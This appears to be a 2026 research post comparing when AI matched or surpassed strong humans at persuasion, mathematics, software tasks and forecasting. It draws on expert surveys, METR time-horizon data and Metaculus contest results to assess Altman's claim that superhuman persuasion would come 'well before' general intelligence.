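*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one definition of AI that surpasses people at non-physical work. The paper reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It would also have to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

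Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, set a higher standard but expect AI to meet it much sooner. The AI must outperform the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and their estimates of the chance that this happens before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

People also use "intelligence" more loosely, to mean skill at demanding mental work such as proving theorems, writing software or forecasting events. With this definition, we can compare persuasion with each of these skills directly, without waiting for AI to master every occupation.

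Under the two broad definitions, AI could not beat professionals at all non-physical work before it beat them at persuasion, because that work includes sales, fundraising and political campaigning. Persuasion was therefore almost guaranteed to come first. Altman's claim is informative only because he wrote "well before", which implies that persuasion would be one of the earlier skills at which AI overtook people.

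### Four fields compared

The table lists some of the clearest evidence that AI has matched or beaten strong humans in each field. The dates are for the tests or results, so a model may have had the ability much earlier.

| Field | Date | Result | Human comparison | Breadth of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | October 2025 to May 2026 | AI won | Champion debaters and professional canvassers | Narrow: typed conversations with strangers about ten policies and one charity |
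| Mathematics | November 2026 | A mathematician working with AI posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Everyone who had tried before | Narrow: one extremely hard problem |
| Software | November 2026 | AI usually matched or beat people | Skilled people tested by METR | Broader: many tasks, mostly with checkable answers |
| Forecasting | May to September 2026 | AI tied with professionals and won an open contest | Ten professionals; all entrants in the contest | Many subjects, but only one kind of task |

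AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude found and posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers. This is a much higher standard than beating debaters, because generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. No experiment has shown AI doing the equivalent in persuasion, which would be to convince someone whom no human could have convinced.

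November 2026 is also too late a date for mathematics as a whole. In August, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that language models could already solve important open problems, and they probably matched strong mathematicians on easier problems before that. The Riemann proof doesn't show that AI has surpassed mathematicians, because a person also worked on it, and a separate proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, found without AI, was reported the same day.

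For software, METR measures a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon can complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

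The exact number of hours is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although it would hardly affect the doubling time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents also do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic checks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's data with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. AI's skill at other work, like its skill at persuasion, can therefore look much stronger in tests than in ordinary use.

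In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the contest before. The win doesn't show that AI forecasts better than the best people, because many bots entered and one of them may have been lucky.

Metaculus' comparison of bots with professional forecasters is a better test. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Four of the professionals individually beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found a tie in July, but its human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation.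 AI has caught up with strong human forecasters but hasn't clearly passed them, while in persuasion it clearly outperforms the experts tested.

### When did the abilities arrive?

The contests against expert persuaders began on 16 October 2025. Nobody had run a comparable test on earlier models, so AI may already have been able to beat champion debaters for some time.

An indirect comparison suggests that AI could surpass people at persuasion by the spring of 2025. In the large British experiments on political persuasion, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 points. In the later contests, also in Britain, elite debaters moved people by 8.3 points. The issues and questions were different, so the gap doesn't prove that the model would have beaten the debaters, but it makes it plausible that AI surpassed people before those contests. In early 2024, GPT-4 had no clear lead even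 over ordinary people unless it had personal data about the people it was trying to persuade. However, that result is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do, because its instructions kept its messages very short.

It is easier to date when AI caught up at forecasting, because Metaculus has repeated its comparison of bots with professionals. The professionals beat the best bots by 17.7 points per question in the first quarter of 2025 and by 20.0 in the second. By spring 2026, when Metaculus compared them on 99 questions, the lead was 1.25 points. The bots must have caught up in the year between. If AI passed the debaters in spring 2025, it did so between a few months and a year before it caught up with the forecasters.

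Claude Opus 4.6 was better than champion debaters at changing minds and was consistently the most persuasive model in the expert contests. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its time horizon on software tasks as about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. It would therefore still fail about half of the programming tasks that take a person a day or two. In spring 2025, the best models failed about half of the tasks that take an hour. These results are good evidence for Altman's view that persuasion would come early.

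It also bears on Barnes' question of whether powerful persuasion would arrive at least a year before long-range planning. Even 27 hours is far short of a plan that takes months, so persuasion could still arrive a year or more earlier. But winning a 14-minute argument about the pension age doesn't show that AI has met any of Barnes' definitions of powerful persuasion, which all depend on lasting trust or influence.

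### Did a poor training signal hold persuasion back?

There is a good argument that AI should have surpassed people at persuasion later than at other work. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the score each one receives. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this has worked well for code and mathematics because software can check the answers. The method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

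A program can test code in seconds, but scoring a persuasive conversation takes a person's time. Participants in the expert contests earned about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80. The results are also noisy. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers who want to compare two versions of a chatbot to within one point either way need about

2 × (1.96 × 25)² ≈ 4,800

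conversations with each version. That comes to 9,600 conversations, or about £27,000 in pay. (Asking people for their opinion beforehand would reduce this.)

A million conversations would cost £2.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford, so cost alone is a weak reason for persuasion to lag. Delay is a better reason, because a company training a model to change opinions for ten months would have to wait ten months for its scores. At the current rate, software time horizons would grow almost sevenfold in that time. The company could use immediate scores instead, but it might then train a model whose effects soon fade.

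AI had a clear lead over expert persuaders while professional forecasters were still competitive with it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the quality of the training signal decides the order in which AI surpasses strong humans. If it did, we would expect mathematics and software to come first, then forecasting, where answers are easy to score but arrive slowly, and persuasion last.

The likely reason is that models didn't need much training in persuasion to become good at it. They had learned a huge number of facts and could write fluently and quickly, which was enough to beat people in a typed argument. Models have done less well at other work without checkable answers. METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the results useful, though METR rates the newest models as borderline above its bar, up from clearly below it a year ago. Models were also worse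 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Persuasion's poor training signal may matter more from now on. Software time horizons grew about 27-fold in 20 months, while Google found no significant gain in persuasiveness between two generations of Gemini. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because opinion scales have a maximum and the length of a programming task doesn't. Still, persuasion could have reached expert level early and then improved more slowly than skills that are easier to train.

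### How long is "well before"?

On the broad definitions, AI surpassed people at persuasion first. It beat expert persuaders by May 2026 at the latest, and METR's tests of judgement show that it still isn't better than people at everything. If the median expert is right about 2050, the lead will be about 24 years, which clearly counts as "well before". If the AI that Lifland and colleagues describe arrives at the end of 2027, the lead will be a little over two years, or nearly three if AI was already better than debaters in spring 2025, which is still a long time in a field that changes this quickly.

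The 2050 forecast may be too late. In 2025, the median expert on the same panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 4% a year, but the Anthropic mathematician posted the Riemann proof the next year. The experts were also too cautious about software. In the spring of 2026, they expected the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. These two surprises make a shorter lead more likely, though they don't show that the 2050 forecast is wrong, since it also covers much harder kinds of work.

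Comparing one kind of persuasion with all mental work makes an early lead for persuasion almost inevitable. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, when AI was still far from general intelligence. It would be fairer to compare narrow skills with other narrow skills, or broad ones with other broad ones.

Among narrow skills, AI seems to have reached expert level at typed persuasion somewhat before it did at forecasting and long software tasks. Whether it did so before mathematics is unclear, because the Riemann hypothesis is a much harder test than a debate. A lead of months or perhaps a year gives only modest support to the prediction that superhuman persuasion would come "well before" other abilities.

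If persuasion is defined more broadly, AI may have surpassed people at some other work first. Linch, who uses a broader definition, rates current AI below the typical professional at persuasion, while mathematicians are already using AI to settle problems that no one had settled before. Linch adds that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity, partly because academic studies lag behind the models. The order is therefore uncertain, and current models may be better persuaders than any published experiment has shown.
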